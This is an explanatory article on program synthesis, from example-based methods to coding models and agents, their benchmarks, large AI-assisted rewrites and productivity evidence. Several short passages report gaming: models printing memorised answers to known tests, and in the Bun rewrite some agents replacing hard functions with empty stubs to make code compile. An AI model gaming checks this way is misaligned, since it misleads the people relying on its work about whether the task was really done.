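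With the full budget of examples and oracle calls, o3-mini was the best of 18 models. It solved 52.7% of the tasks when the functions had a generic name and 59.5% when they kept their original names, such as "is_palindrome", a difference of about 76 functions. Llama 3.1 405B gained more, going from 26.7% to 38.6%. A descriptive name is a short verbal specification that makes some programs much more probable than the examples alone do. Names may also have helped the models recall solutions from their training data, since the functions come from public benchmarks. Either way, the models were able to write some of the functions they failed on under generic names, because they solved them when given the original names.

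### Choosing which question to ask

Asking the user for another example is often the surest way to choose the right program, but each question takes the user's time, so the system should ask about inputs for which the remaining candidates give different outputs. FlashFill got such a feature in 2015, and later systems chose their questions more carefully, but all of these systems worked in small special-purpose languages. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) presented a method for Python.

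Their method needs a *prior over programs*, which gives each program a probability before the system asks any questions. Chan and Cotterell use the probability that a language model would write the program when given the initial examples. The system then works like this:

1. It draws 64 random inputs of the kind the program should handle. In the experiments, a language model generated them.
2. It samples 64 programs from the language model, removes those that contradict the examples, and puts programs that agree on all 64 inputs into one group.
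3. It selects the input whose answer should be most informative and asks for the correct output.
4. It removes the programs that gave a different output. If too few remain, it samples new ones with the latest examples included in the prompt.
5. It stops when one group has more than half of the total probability, and returns a program from that group.

Informativeness here means *expected information gain*, the average amount by which the answer will reduce the uncertainty about which group is correct. Every group predicts one definite output for each input. The gain is therefore the entropy of the predictions, −Σ q log₂ q, where q is the total probability of the groups that predict a particular output. Suppose the three programs at the start of this section have probabilities of 0.45 for "reverse", 0.35 for "sort, then reverse" and 0.2 for "subtract from 4". Three possible questions compare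 as follows:

| Input to ask about | Reverse | Sort, then reverse | Subtract from 4 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3, 4] | [4, 3, 2] | [4, 3, 2] | [2, 1, 0] | 0.72 bits |
| [3, 2, 1] | [1, 2, 3] | [3, 2, 1] | [1, 2, 3] | 0.93 bits |
| [2, 1, 3] | [3, 1, 2] | [3, 2, 1] | [2, 3, 1] | 1.51 bits |

The system would ask about [2, 1, 3], because any of the three answers leaves only one program.

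Programs sampled later come from a model that has been given more examples, so their frequencies no longer match the prior. The system corrects for this by weighting each program by its original probability divided by its current one. When Chan and Cotterell weighted all fitting programs equally instead, the method needed significantly more examples.

They also prove a limit on the number of questions. If an answer carries at least one bit of information, it eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so the correct group's share at least doubles. A correct group that starts at 1% reaches at least 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, and the search ends after at most six questions. More generally, let P be the correct group's initial probability, which must be no more than a half, and let every answer carry at least γ bits. The number of questions is then at most

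(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2P)), rounded down, plus 1.

### How wrong the chosen program can be

A program that agrees with the correct one on every sampled input may still be wrong on others. Chan and Cotterell adapt a result from learning theory to limit the share of future inputs on which this happens:

error ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N

Here p is the prior probability of the returned program, N is the number of sampled inputs, and δ is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the bound fail. For p = 10⁻⁶, δ = 0.05 and N = 256, the bound is (13.8 + 3.0) / 256 = 0.066, so with 95% confidence the program is wrong on at most about 6.6% of inputs.

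The bound holds because a program that is wrong on a share e of all inputs matches the correct program on N random inputs with probability (1 − e)^N, which is at most exp(−eN). For an error of 6.6% and 256 inputs, exp(−eN) is about 5 in 100 million, which is p times δ. Likewise, any program whose error exceeds its own bound has a chance of at most its own p times δ of matching the whole sample. The prior probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1, so the chance that at least one such program matches the whole sample is at most δ.

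This also gives a more precise reason to prefer short or typical programs. A program with a higher prior probability gets a tighter bound from the same number of inputs. The effect is fairly weak, though. Reducing p a millionfold, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², raises the bound in the example only from 6.6% to 12%.

The bound holds only under certain conditions:

- The 256 inputs must be independent random draws from the same distribution as the inputs on which the program will later run. If users often enter something that the sample rarely contains, the true error may be much higher.
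- The prior must not depend on which inputs the sample happens to contain.
- The returned program must agree with the correct one on all 256 inputs.

The system doesn't check the last condition directly, because that would require asking for all 256 outputs. With p = 10⁻⁶ and one bit per answer, it needs at most 19 questions, and it uses the probabilities to infer agreement on the remaining outputs. If a wrong group starts with a higher probability than the correct one and fits every answer, this inference fails and the system returns a wrong program, a case the 6.6% bound doesn't cover.

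Sampling more inputs tightens the bound but also splits the programs into smaller groups, so the correct group starts with a lower probability. When Chan and Cotterell varied N from 2 to 256, larger samples made the system less likely to choose the correct group, but more likely to be right when it did. Their main experiments used 64 inputs, for which the same p and δ give a much weaker bound of 26%.

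### An overconfident prior

Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC with the function names hidden. They compared it with the benchmark's original setup, in which the language model chooses its own questions and decides when to stop. The table shows the share of functions solved when starting from one example or ten.

| Model | Original setup, 1 example | New method, 1 example | Original setup, 10 examples | New method, 10 examples |
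|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4% | 16.6% | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 21.2% | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | 15.6% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | 29.9% | 41.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | 26.4% | 22.6% |

The largest gain was 22 percentage points, for Olmo 3 7B starting from ten examples. The new method also used up to 10.5 fewer examples per task on average, even though it was allowed no oracle calls and the original setup was allowed two. Ministral 8B did worse with the new method in both cases. These CodeARC results are newer than those of Wei and colleagues, but they cover only open models with at most 32 billion weights, so they are weak evidence of how well current frontier models would do.

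The new method samples about 110 programs per task, but this extra computation explains only part of the gain. Chan and Cotterell also sampled 112 programs without asking any questions and returned one from the largest group that fitted the initial example. In this comparison, using Qwen2.5 32B, sampling alone solved 22.4% of the tasks and the full method solved 34.2%.

Which inputs the system asked about mattered less than whether the language model wrote a correct program at all. Choosing inputs at random instead of by information gain took about one extra example per task, and accuracy stayed within six points for every model. But when starting from one example, between 13% and 49% of runs, depending on the model, ended with no sampled program that fitted all the answers.

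In most of the other failures, the system returned a wrong program. If the prior were accurate, a group with more than half the probability would be correct more than half the time. By Chan and Cotterell's figures, the system was right in only 28% to 48% of the runs in which a group reached that threshold. It also stopped early, using an average of between 2.3 and 2.7 examples, including the initial one, in runs that returned a program.

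The language models' probabilities were therefore overconfident. For all six models, a direct comparison of the prior with the hidden functions also showed that the most probable group was correct far less often than its probability implied. Some of the wrong programs may have failed only on unusual inputs, since the testing tool searches for any difference and the theory guarantees agreement only on typical inputs. The hidden functions may also differ from what people normally want, in which case the prior might be more accurate for real users.

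Real users would also make mistakes, whereas the answers in these experiments came from the hidden function and were always correct. The method gives zero probability to any program that contradicts an answer, so a single typing error could eliminate the correct program.

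## Specifying the program in words, tests or a score

A short description can rule out more wrong programs than several extra examples. Balog and colleagues ended the DeepCoder paper with two plans. One was to let the system read a description of the problem, so the examples would not have to supply all the information. The other was to produce better training data with generative models of source code, which learn what programs usually look like and can write new ones.

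Coding models, the large language models that now write programs, fulfilled both plans and went further. They learn from code that people wrote, and they write the requested program themselves rather than only supplying training data for another system.

These systems use the core of DeepCoder's method, in which a neural network proposes programs, the computer runs them, and the system keeps those that fit the specification. They don't use DeepCoder's small language or exhaustive search, so the model has to propose a correct program within the number of attempts the user can run.

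### Codex and pass@k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They collected Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and filtered them down to 159 GB. Codex learned by predicting the next token of this code. Python programmers often begin a function with a description, called a docstring, and write the code after it. A model that has learned to continue such files can therefore turn a description into code.

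Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems they wrote by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. One problem is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, with the example [5, 8, 7, 1] → 12. Many programs fit this example, including one that adds the first and third numbers. The description is ambiguous too, because positions might start at 0 or at 1. The example shows that they start at 0, because the even positions then hold 5 and 7, which add up to 12. If they started at 1, the even positions would hold 8 and 1, and the answer would be 1.

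The largest version of Codex, with 12 billion weights, solved this problem on about 17% of its attempts. Ten independent attempts would include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Chen and colleagues call this kind of figure *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. Generating only k programs per problem would give a noisy estimate. They therefore generated n = 200, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

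pass@k = average over all problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only failures. Suppose 2 of 10 programs pass and k is 3. Of the 120 possible choices, 56 contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, gives 0.49, which is too low on average because it allows the same failed program to be drawn more than once. Researchers still use pass@k, for example in *CodeForge-MA* (2026).

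Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem and just over 70% with 100. GPT-3, a language model of similar design without special training on code, solved none.

The gain from repeated attempts depends on being able to recognise a correct program. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Codex on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and with 100 attempts it produced at least one program that passed the tests for 77.5% of them. But when the system had to choose one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the program with the highest average probability per token, it solved only 44.5%. This is the same ranking problem as before, except that a description specifies the program instead of examples.

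Codex also failed more often on longer tasks. Chen and colleagues made descriptions by chaining simple text operations, such as converting to lower case and then removing every third character. Each additional operation cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three, so five more operations would require at least 32 times as many attempts. DeepCoder's search also took exponentially longer as programs grew, but Codex needed more attempts because it made more mistakes. When asked to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four numbers, Codex left w unchanged and multiplied only two of the numbers. Later models are much better at following such instructions.

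### AlphaCode's million attempts

DeepCoder's example programs imitated the easiest problems on competition websites. DeepMind's AlphaCode attempted real competition problems, and two of its developers, Nate Kushman and Pushmeet Kohli, had earlier worked on TerpreT. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) illustrates the task with a problem about typing. You type a given string one letter at a time, but you may replace any keystroke with backspace, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must decide whether you can produce a second given string this way.

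AlphaCode's solution compares the two strings from the end. If the last letters match, it moves on to the letters before them. If they don't, it skips two letters of the first string, the one that backspace replaces and the one it deletes. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb". This solution needs a loop, which DeepCoder's language lacked, and an idea that the problem statement doesn't mention.

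The full system works as follows:

1. **Pretraining.** The model learns from 715 GB of public code in twelve programming languages.
2. **Fine-tuning.** It trains on about 13,000 competition problems with many human solutions, each labelled as correct or incorrect. When it solves a new problem, its instructions include the label for a correct solution.
3. **Sampling.** It writes up to a million programs per problem, half in Python and half in C++. The system adds random topics and difficulty ratings to the problem statement to make the programs more varied.
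4. **Filtering.** The system runs every program on the examples in the problem statement and discards those that fail, which removes more than 99%.
5. **Clustering.** A second model writes new inputs, and the system groups programs that give the same outputs on them. It submits one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a total of ten.

Submitting from the largest groups first worked best, another sign that agreement between programs is evidence of correctness.

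Pretraining on human code raised the share of problems solved from 10.5% to 21.5% for a version with about a billion weights, given 100,000 attempts per problem and no clustering. The best version solved 21.0% with a thousand attempts per problem and 34.2% with a million, so a thousand times as many attempts added only about 13 percentage points.

Li and colleagues point out that the filtering step is programming by example. AlphaCode's largest model found at least one program that fitted the examples for 92% of the problems. But the problem statements contained fewer than two examples on average, and most of the problems with a fitting program remained unsolved after ten submissions. Better selection would have helped, since some of the unsubmitted programs were correct.

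In ten contests on Codeforces, a programming competition site, AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3%, close to the median human competitor. It wrote all its programs before testing any of them, so it couldn't use failed attempts to improve later ones.

### Using test results as a reward

AlphaCode ran the examples only after the model had finished writing its programs, whereas reinforcement learning uses test results to improve the model. The model writes several programs for a training problem, a computer tests them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the ones that passed and less likely to produce the ones that failed.

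When test results are the reward, any program that passes counts as a success, including one that no person has written. DeepCoder's network was instead trained to predict the functions in the generator's program, even if another program would have done the same job.

DeepCoder-14B, a 2025 model that shares DeepCoder's name, is a well-documented example. It has 14 billion weights and comes from the Agentica project and the company Together AI. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCoder: A Fully Open-Source 14B Coder at O3-mini Level*, published the model along with its training data and code. They trained an existing model, which could already reason at length before answering, on 24,000 competition problems.

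Bad tests give misleading rewards, so Luo and colleagues kept a problem only if it had at least five tests and its official solution passed them all. With fewer tests, the model tended to recognise common test inputs and print memorised answers.

The reward is 1 if a program passes every test they run and 0 otherwise. Some problems have hundreds of tests, so they run only the 15 with the longest inputs, which they expect to be the hardest, and give the program 6 to 12 seconds for each. They give no partial credit, such as a reward of 0.8 for passing 12 of 15 tests, because it could teach the model to print the answers to known tests or to handle only the simple cases.

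The disadvantage of an all-or-nothing reward is that the model learns nothing from problems that are much too easy or too hard. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, a description of another model trained on the same 24,000 problems, gives the formula that turns rewards into a training signal. The model writes eight programs for each problem, and each program gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

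If two of the eight programs pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successes each get an advantage of +1.73, and the six failures each get −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the problem provides no training signal. Nous Research could therefore leave out about 10,000 of its 24,000 problems, which its starting model consistently solved. DeepCoder-14B's developers also filtered some of their problems by difficulty before training, according to Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*.

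The table shows how the training changed the share of problems solved in one attempt on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. The test problems were newer than the LiveCodeBench problems used in training. A response includes the model's reasoning and its program.

| Maximum response length | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 50.2% | 45.6% |
| 32,000 tokens | 53.0% | 57.9% |
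| 64,000 tokens | 53.0% | 60.6% |

The trained model did better only when it was allowed to give long responses. Their average length grew from 8,000 to 17,500 tokens during training, so a 16,000-token limit cut many of them off. This suggests that the model improved partly by learning to reason for longer.

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, DeepCoder-14B roughly matched a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that used little reasoning (60.9%). Its estimated Codeforces rating was 1936, up from 1791 before the final stage of training. AlphaCode's rating was 1238, although its larger model had 41 billion weights and it sampled far more programs. The ratings come from different contests and calculations, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap. Most of the progress came before the final stage, since the model Luo and colleagues started from was already far ahead of AlphaCode.

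Nous Research raised its own model's score on a slightly different set of LiveCodeBench problems from 60.8% to 67.9%. The company warns in its report that good training problems are running out, because the internet has only tens of thousands of competition problems. The researcher who trained the model had once taken nearly two years and about a thousand problems to improve by a similar amount in programming contests. The model took four days but needed 24 times as many problems. One possible remedy is to have models invent new problems, much as DeepCoder generated its own training tasks, but Nous Research found that models were still much worse than people at inventing good ones.

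### Agents that read, edit, run and revise

Competition problems come with a complete description and need only a single new program. Most programming involves changing existing software, which may be far too large for a model to read at once. A coding agent handles this by letting the model look things up and try things out. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes how OpenAI's current Codex, an agent named after the 2021 model, does this. A program called a harness connects the model to the user's computer and repeats a simple loop:

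1. The harness sends the model the user's request and the results so far.
2. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, such as an instruction to open a file, change some code or run the tests.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the model's input, and returns to the first step.

The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness also has to manage what goes into the input as the work gets longer.

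Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the same loop for its agent, Claude Code. If a user asks for a "like" button on a website, the agent reads the site's code, adds the button, runs the tests, and returns the result for the user to check.

An agent's model runs again after every result, unlike DeepCoder's network. If a test fails with a message that a variable doesn't exist, the model can look for the misspelled name and correct it. Neo also learned from failures, but only by using facts someone had written about each function. A coding model has learned what error messages usually mean from human code and text, so it can use those messages in ordinary programming languages.

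Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) used the reward from DeepCoder-14B to train an agent on 4,500 tasks from real software projects. The agent, a model with 32 billion weights, could run commands, search and edit files, and submit its work. The reward was 1 if the changed software passed a selection of tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The selection included tests that had failed before the change, to check that the agent had solved the problem, and tests that had already passed, to check that it had not broken anything else.

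An agent can take many steps before it gets this single reward, which makes it hard to tell which steps were useful. For example, it might fix a bug by its tenth step and then edit unrelated files until it runs out of time. If the tests still pass, a reward would reinforce the pointless edits too. The researchers therefore excluded from training any attempt that ended by reaching a limit on time, length or steps, so the agent earned a reward only if it deliberately submitted its work.

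Training raised the agent's score from 23% to 42% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects. The agent also began to check unusual inputs and to run a project's existing tests before submitting, although nobody had rewarded these habits directly. The researchers reported these habits from individual cases and did not measure how common they were.

Repeated attempts helped here too, with at least one of 16 attempts succeeding on 71% of the problems. To choose among the attempts, the researchers combined a model trained to recognise good solutions with tests written by another language model, and this solved 59%. Ranking the attempts was therefore still a problem, but the agent could get more than half of the possible gain without seeing the official tests. These results are for a small open model from mid-2025, and today's leading agents can do much longer tasks.

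When a project has no tests for a requested change, an agent can write its own. These tests help catch slips, but if the agent has misunderstood the request, it may repeat the mistake in both the program and the tests.

### When the specification is a score

Some tasks have no single correct output, but a computer can measure how good a result is. For example, a delivery company may want a program that plans short routes, even if the company doesn't know the shortest possible length. The specification is then a score, and the system looks for a program that makes the score as high as possible.

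Google DeepMind announced such a system, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Matej Balog, DeepCoder's first author, was one of its developers. The user provides a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs a program and returns its score. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It selects some earlier programs from a database, favouring those with high scores but keeping some variety.
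2. It shows them to a language model, together with their scores, and asks for changes.
3. It makes the changes and runs the evaluator on the new program.
4. It adds the program and its score to the database.

This is close to the local search that works very badly for finding list programs from examples, where a nearly correct program can produce an output that looks completely wrong. It works better here because, in suitable tasks, a slightly better program gets a slightly higher score, so the system can build on small improvements. The language model also proposes sensible changes instead of random ones, and the variety in the database makes the search less likely to get stuck on one approach.

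A score gives partial credit, so it carries the risk that Luo and colleagues wanted to avoid. If the route-planning score measures only distance, the highest-scoring program may skip some deliveries. The evaluator therefore has to check everything the user cares about.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of smaller blocks and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes one fewer, for matrices that may contain complex numbers, which include the square roots of negative numbers.

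It improved a program that searches for multiplication methods by gradient descent, rather than writing a method directly. The score depended on how few multiplications the methods found by that program needed. Gradient descent had failed on many of the TerpreT tasks, but here a language model could keep redesigning the procedure around it.

Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra, so no one has to trust the language model. In June 2025, the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a method that also takes 48 multiplications but doesn't need complex numbers. The practical benefit is small. For very large matrices, theorists already knew methods that need far fewer multiplications than repeated use of this one.

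### Copying from the training code

A model trained on human code can copy it, although the 2017 reports that DeepCoder stole code were wrong. In 2021, GitHub studied how often copying happened during an internal trial of Copilot, its coding assistant, which ran on a version of Codex. Nearly 300 employees took part, and Copilot made 453,780 suggestions for Python code.

A filter found 473 suggestions that shared a sequence of at least 60 "words", or about six lines, with the training code, counting each bracket or other symbol as a word. Removing near-duplicates left 185. The researcher who ran the study then set aside 144 that were repetitive, were standard lists such as the prime numbers, or followed the obvious way of doing something. The other 41 counted as recitations, which is about one in 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that an employee used Copilot.

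All 41 passages appeared in at least ten files in the training code, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. Copilot usually reproduced them near the start of a file, when it had little other code as context. In one case, it began an empty file with the text of a common software licence, which appeared in the training code more than 700,000 times.

The study probably underestimates copying in a broader sense, because it missed shorter passages and longer ones in which changes such as new variable names interrupted the match. Deciding what counted as a recitation also took some judgement, and GitHub had an interest in a low figure, although it published the matching passages so that others could classify them differently. The rate for one early product in 2021 is weak evidence about current models.

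However, similar code isn't always copied. Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, compared AlphaCode's programs with human ones and found four exact matches, all on easy problems. People who solve an easy problem independently may also write the same few lines. Li and colleagues searched AlphaCode's training data for long passages from its correct solutions and concluded that it did not solve problems by copying.

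Copying matters legally because much public code comes with a licence that requires users to credit its authors or keep a copyright notice. GitHub's study proposed that Copilot show users where a matching passage came from, so they could give credit or reject the suggestion. In November 2022, a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed their claim that Copilot unlawfully removed copyright information, because they had not shown that it produced identical copies of their work. The judge allowed claims about breaches of open-source licences to continue, and the programmers appealed against the dismissal.

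## Judging how much of programming has been automated

The term "automatic programming" is older than program synthesis. In the 1940s it meant automating the punching of holes in paper tape, and later translating languages such as Fortran into machine instructions. The computer scientist David Parnas traced this history in 1985 and concluded that the term had always been a flattering name for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.

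The share of code that a machine writes is a poor measure of how much programming has been automated. A compiler translates a Fortran program into machine instructions and produces every one of them, so by that measure compilers automated nearly all programming decades ago. But programmers still needed skill to decide exactly what a program should do and to express it in Fortran.

Coding models could be another step of the same kind, with English as the new higher-level language. However, a Fortran program specifies what the computer should do in nearly every case, while a request in English leaves much unspecified. Someone who asks an agent to add a "like" button to a website probably won't say what should happen when a visitor clicks it twice. The agent has to decide, as a programmer would have before. So a better measure of automation is how many of these decisions an agent can make well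 without help.

In 2017, Marc Brockschmidt, one of DeepCoder's developers, told Nextgov that they were "targeting the people who can't or don't want to code" but could specify their problem. He compared the idea to Excel working out a formula for its user. Many people without training in programming now make software by describing it to a model and accepting the code without reading it closely. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named this "vibe coding" in February 2025, and Collins English Dictionary chose the term as its word of the year. But the largest well-documented projects come from expert programmers, who used their expertise to specify, supervise and check the work.

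### Two large rewrites

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. It was written in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having Anthropic's Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, and he mostly used a then-unreleased version of Claude Fable 5.

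The work went through these stages:

1. **Rules.** Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Agents then went through every data structure to work out how long each piece of memory had to last.
2. **Trial.** Agents translated three of the 1,448 files, to test the procedure.
3. **Translation.** Up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each new file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning, so that they would not simply accept it.
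4. **Compiling.** The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which served as a list of jobs for the agents.
5. **Testing.** Agents fixed failures until Bun's existing tests passed on all six platforms.

When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Early on, the agents shared working folders and kept interfering with each other's unfinished files, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

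On one version of Linux, the test suite has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests. The new version still had 19 known regressions, which are things that used to work and no longer did. In one case, the Zig code contained a safety check that also updated a list. The agents translated it into a Rust check that looks almost identical, but Rust leaves such checks out of the version it builds for users. That removed the update too, so the feature worked for Bun's developers but failed for some users. The team fixed all 19, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs that the last Zig version had.

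The 11 days ended when Sumner merged the new code into the main project. Eight weeks later, after 11 rounds of AI security review, that code was still available only as a preview. Anthropic's Claude Code, however, had been running on it since June.

GitHub carried out a similar rewrite more gradually, moving the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust, partly so that other programs could include it directly. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) summarises the account by Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who drove most of the work with a team's support. The team replaced one component at a time, running the old and new code together, and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) adds that the team relied on automated tests and human review.

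| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | over 800,000 lines of new Rust |
| Time | 11 days until merging | about 14.5 weeks |
| Approach | everything at once | one component at a time, in 128 sets of changes |
| Cost of running the models | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Estimated effort without AI | three engineers for a year | a whole team for a year or two |

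The estimates in the last row come from the engineers in charge, whose employers sell the agents they used. They also don't measure how much work the companies avoided. Sumner writes that Bun would never have spent three engineer-years on a rewrite and would have kept fixing memory bugs one by one. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, likewise says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The companies mainly gained better software at a price that made the rewrites worth doing.

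### Why rewrites suit agents

Rewriting software was long one of the riskiest things a company could do. Engineer's Codex quotes a 2000 essay in which Joel Spolsky called Netscape's decision to rewrite its browser the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. Agents have made rewrites less risky, partly because they reduce the work of writing code and partly because a rewrite, unlike most programming tasks, starts with a nearly complete specification.

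The old program serves as that specification. DeepCoder's user supplies five examples, but anyone with a working program can run it on as many inputs as they like to see what the new one should do. Models had the same advantage in the CodeARC benchmark, where they could query the hidden function. The old program is also already divided into parts. ExeDec had to predict useful intermediate results and often got them wrong, whereas each of Bun's Zig files specified what one Rust file should do.

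Bun also had the advantage that its tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the new version. If the tests had been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and could have made the same mistakes in the tests as in the code.

An old program is still an imperfect specification, because the tests cover only some of its behaviour. Engineer's Codex says that agents miss the rest, the hidden behaviour. In another of Bun's regressions, an agent left a temporary number in the translation, which lowered the limit on stored file names from about 8.4 million to 270,272. Evidently no test was big enough to reach the new limit, but some real projects exceeded it.

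These conditions matter for predictions about old software in general. Microsoft once advertised a job with the goal of rewriting a billion lines of code by 2030, at a million lines per engineer per month. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software engineering researcher van Deursen admired the ambition but called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. Sumner has since beaten the advertised rate, at about 1.5 million lines a month, so the speed is possible. But Bun had its original author in charge and an unusually thorough test suite. Van Deursen was writing about government and bank systems, where the authors have often left and nobody is sure what all the code is for.

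A project can also use a looser check than matching the old program's behaviour exactly. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, had a language model translate OpenAI's Codex agent from Rust to Python and judged the result by its scores on public benchmarks for agents. The original had 648,000 lines and the translation had 41,000. Some of the difference is because Python is more compact, but the translation could also leave out any feature the benchmarks never use without lowering its scores.

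New software has no old program to compare it with. Some requirements are easy to test, but Engineer's Codex points out that others, such as how an app should feel to use or whether a feature should exist, usually become clear only through trial and error. Agents can still write most of the code. OpenAI describes a project in which three engineers directing agents started with an empty repository and had about a million lines five months later, after merging roughly 1,500 sets of changes. The engineers' job was to decide what to ask for, and the number of lines doesn't show how good those decisions were.

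### Success rates on everyday tasks

Companies publish their successes more readily than their failures, so projects like these give no idea of how often agents fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, is more useful here because it covers the ordinary work that the company's researchers hand to agents, much of which is programming. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished a task without any human help:

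| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These are success rates for tasks that someone chose to delegate, so they don't mean that agents did 46% of the work. The tasks may also have changed between March and October. If researchers learned which jobs agents do well and stopped delegating the others, the success rate would rise even with the same models. If they delegated harder jobs instead, the figures would understate how much the models improved. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't separate these effects from improvements in the models.

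A task that an agent can't finish alone may still go faster with its help. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers earlier figures from OpenAI, reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Agents did little high-level planning and mostly worked on coding, evaluations, troubleshooting and monitoring.

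The researchers evidently value this help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent in a survey of 101 people said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep their agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, so nobody had to give up any staff. But in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement about research and complained of "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work.

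METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by task length. It gives agents a set of mostly software tasks, times skilled people on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's *time horizon*. In March 2025, METR put the best model's time horizon at about an hour and found that the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had too few tasks long enough for the model to fail. Much stronger models have come out since.

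METR and OpenAI measured different kinds of tasks, which may explain why these horizons seem inconsistent with OpenAI's figures, in which newer models completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with instructions complete enough for a computer to score the result, and the people it timed were usually new to the code. OpenAI's tasks came from ongoing projects, where the person delegating often has background knowledge that they leave out of the request. An agent may therefore be able to complete a day's work that is fully specified but fail at a shorter task in the middle of a real project.

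### Whether programmers get more done

A randomised trial can measure the effect of AI on working programmers more directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, published in July 2025, reports METR's first such trial. In it, 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

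The result applies to early-2025 models and to developers who knew their projects extremely well, so an assistant could add less. It is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is probably the more lasting finding, because so much other evidence on productivity, including OpenAI's survey, relies on people's impressions.

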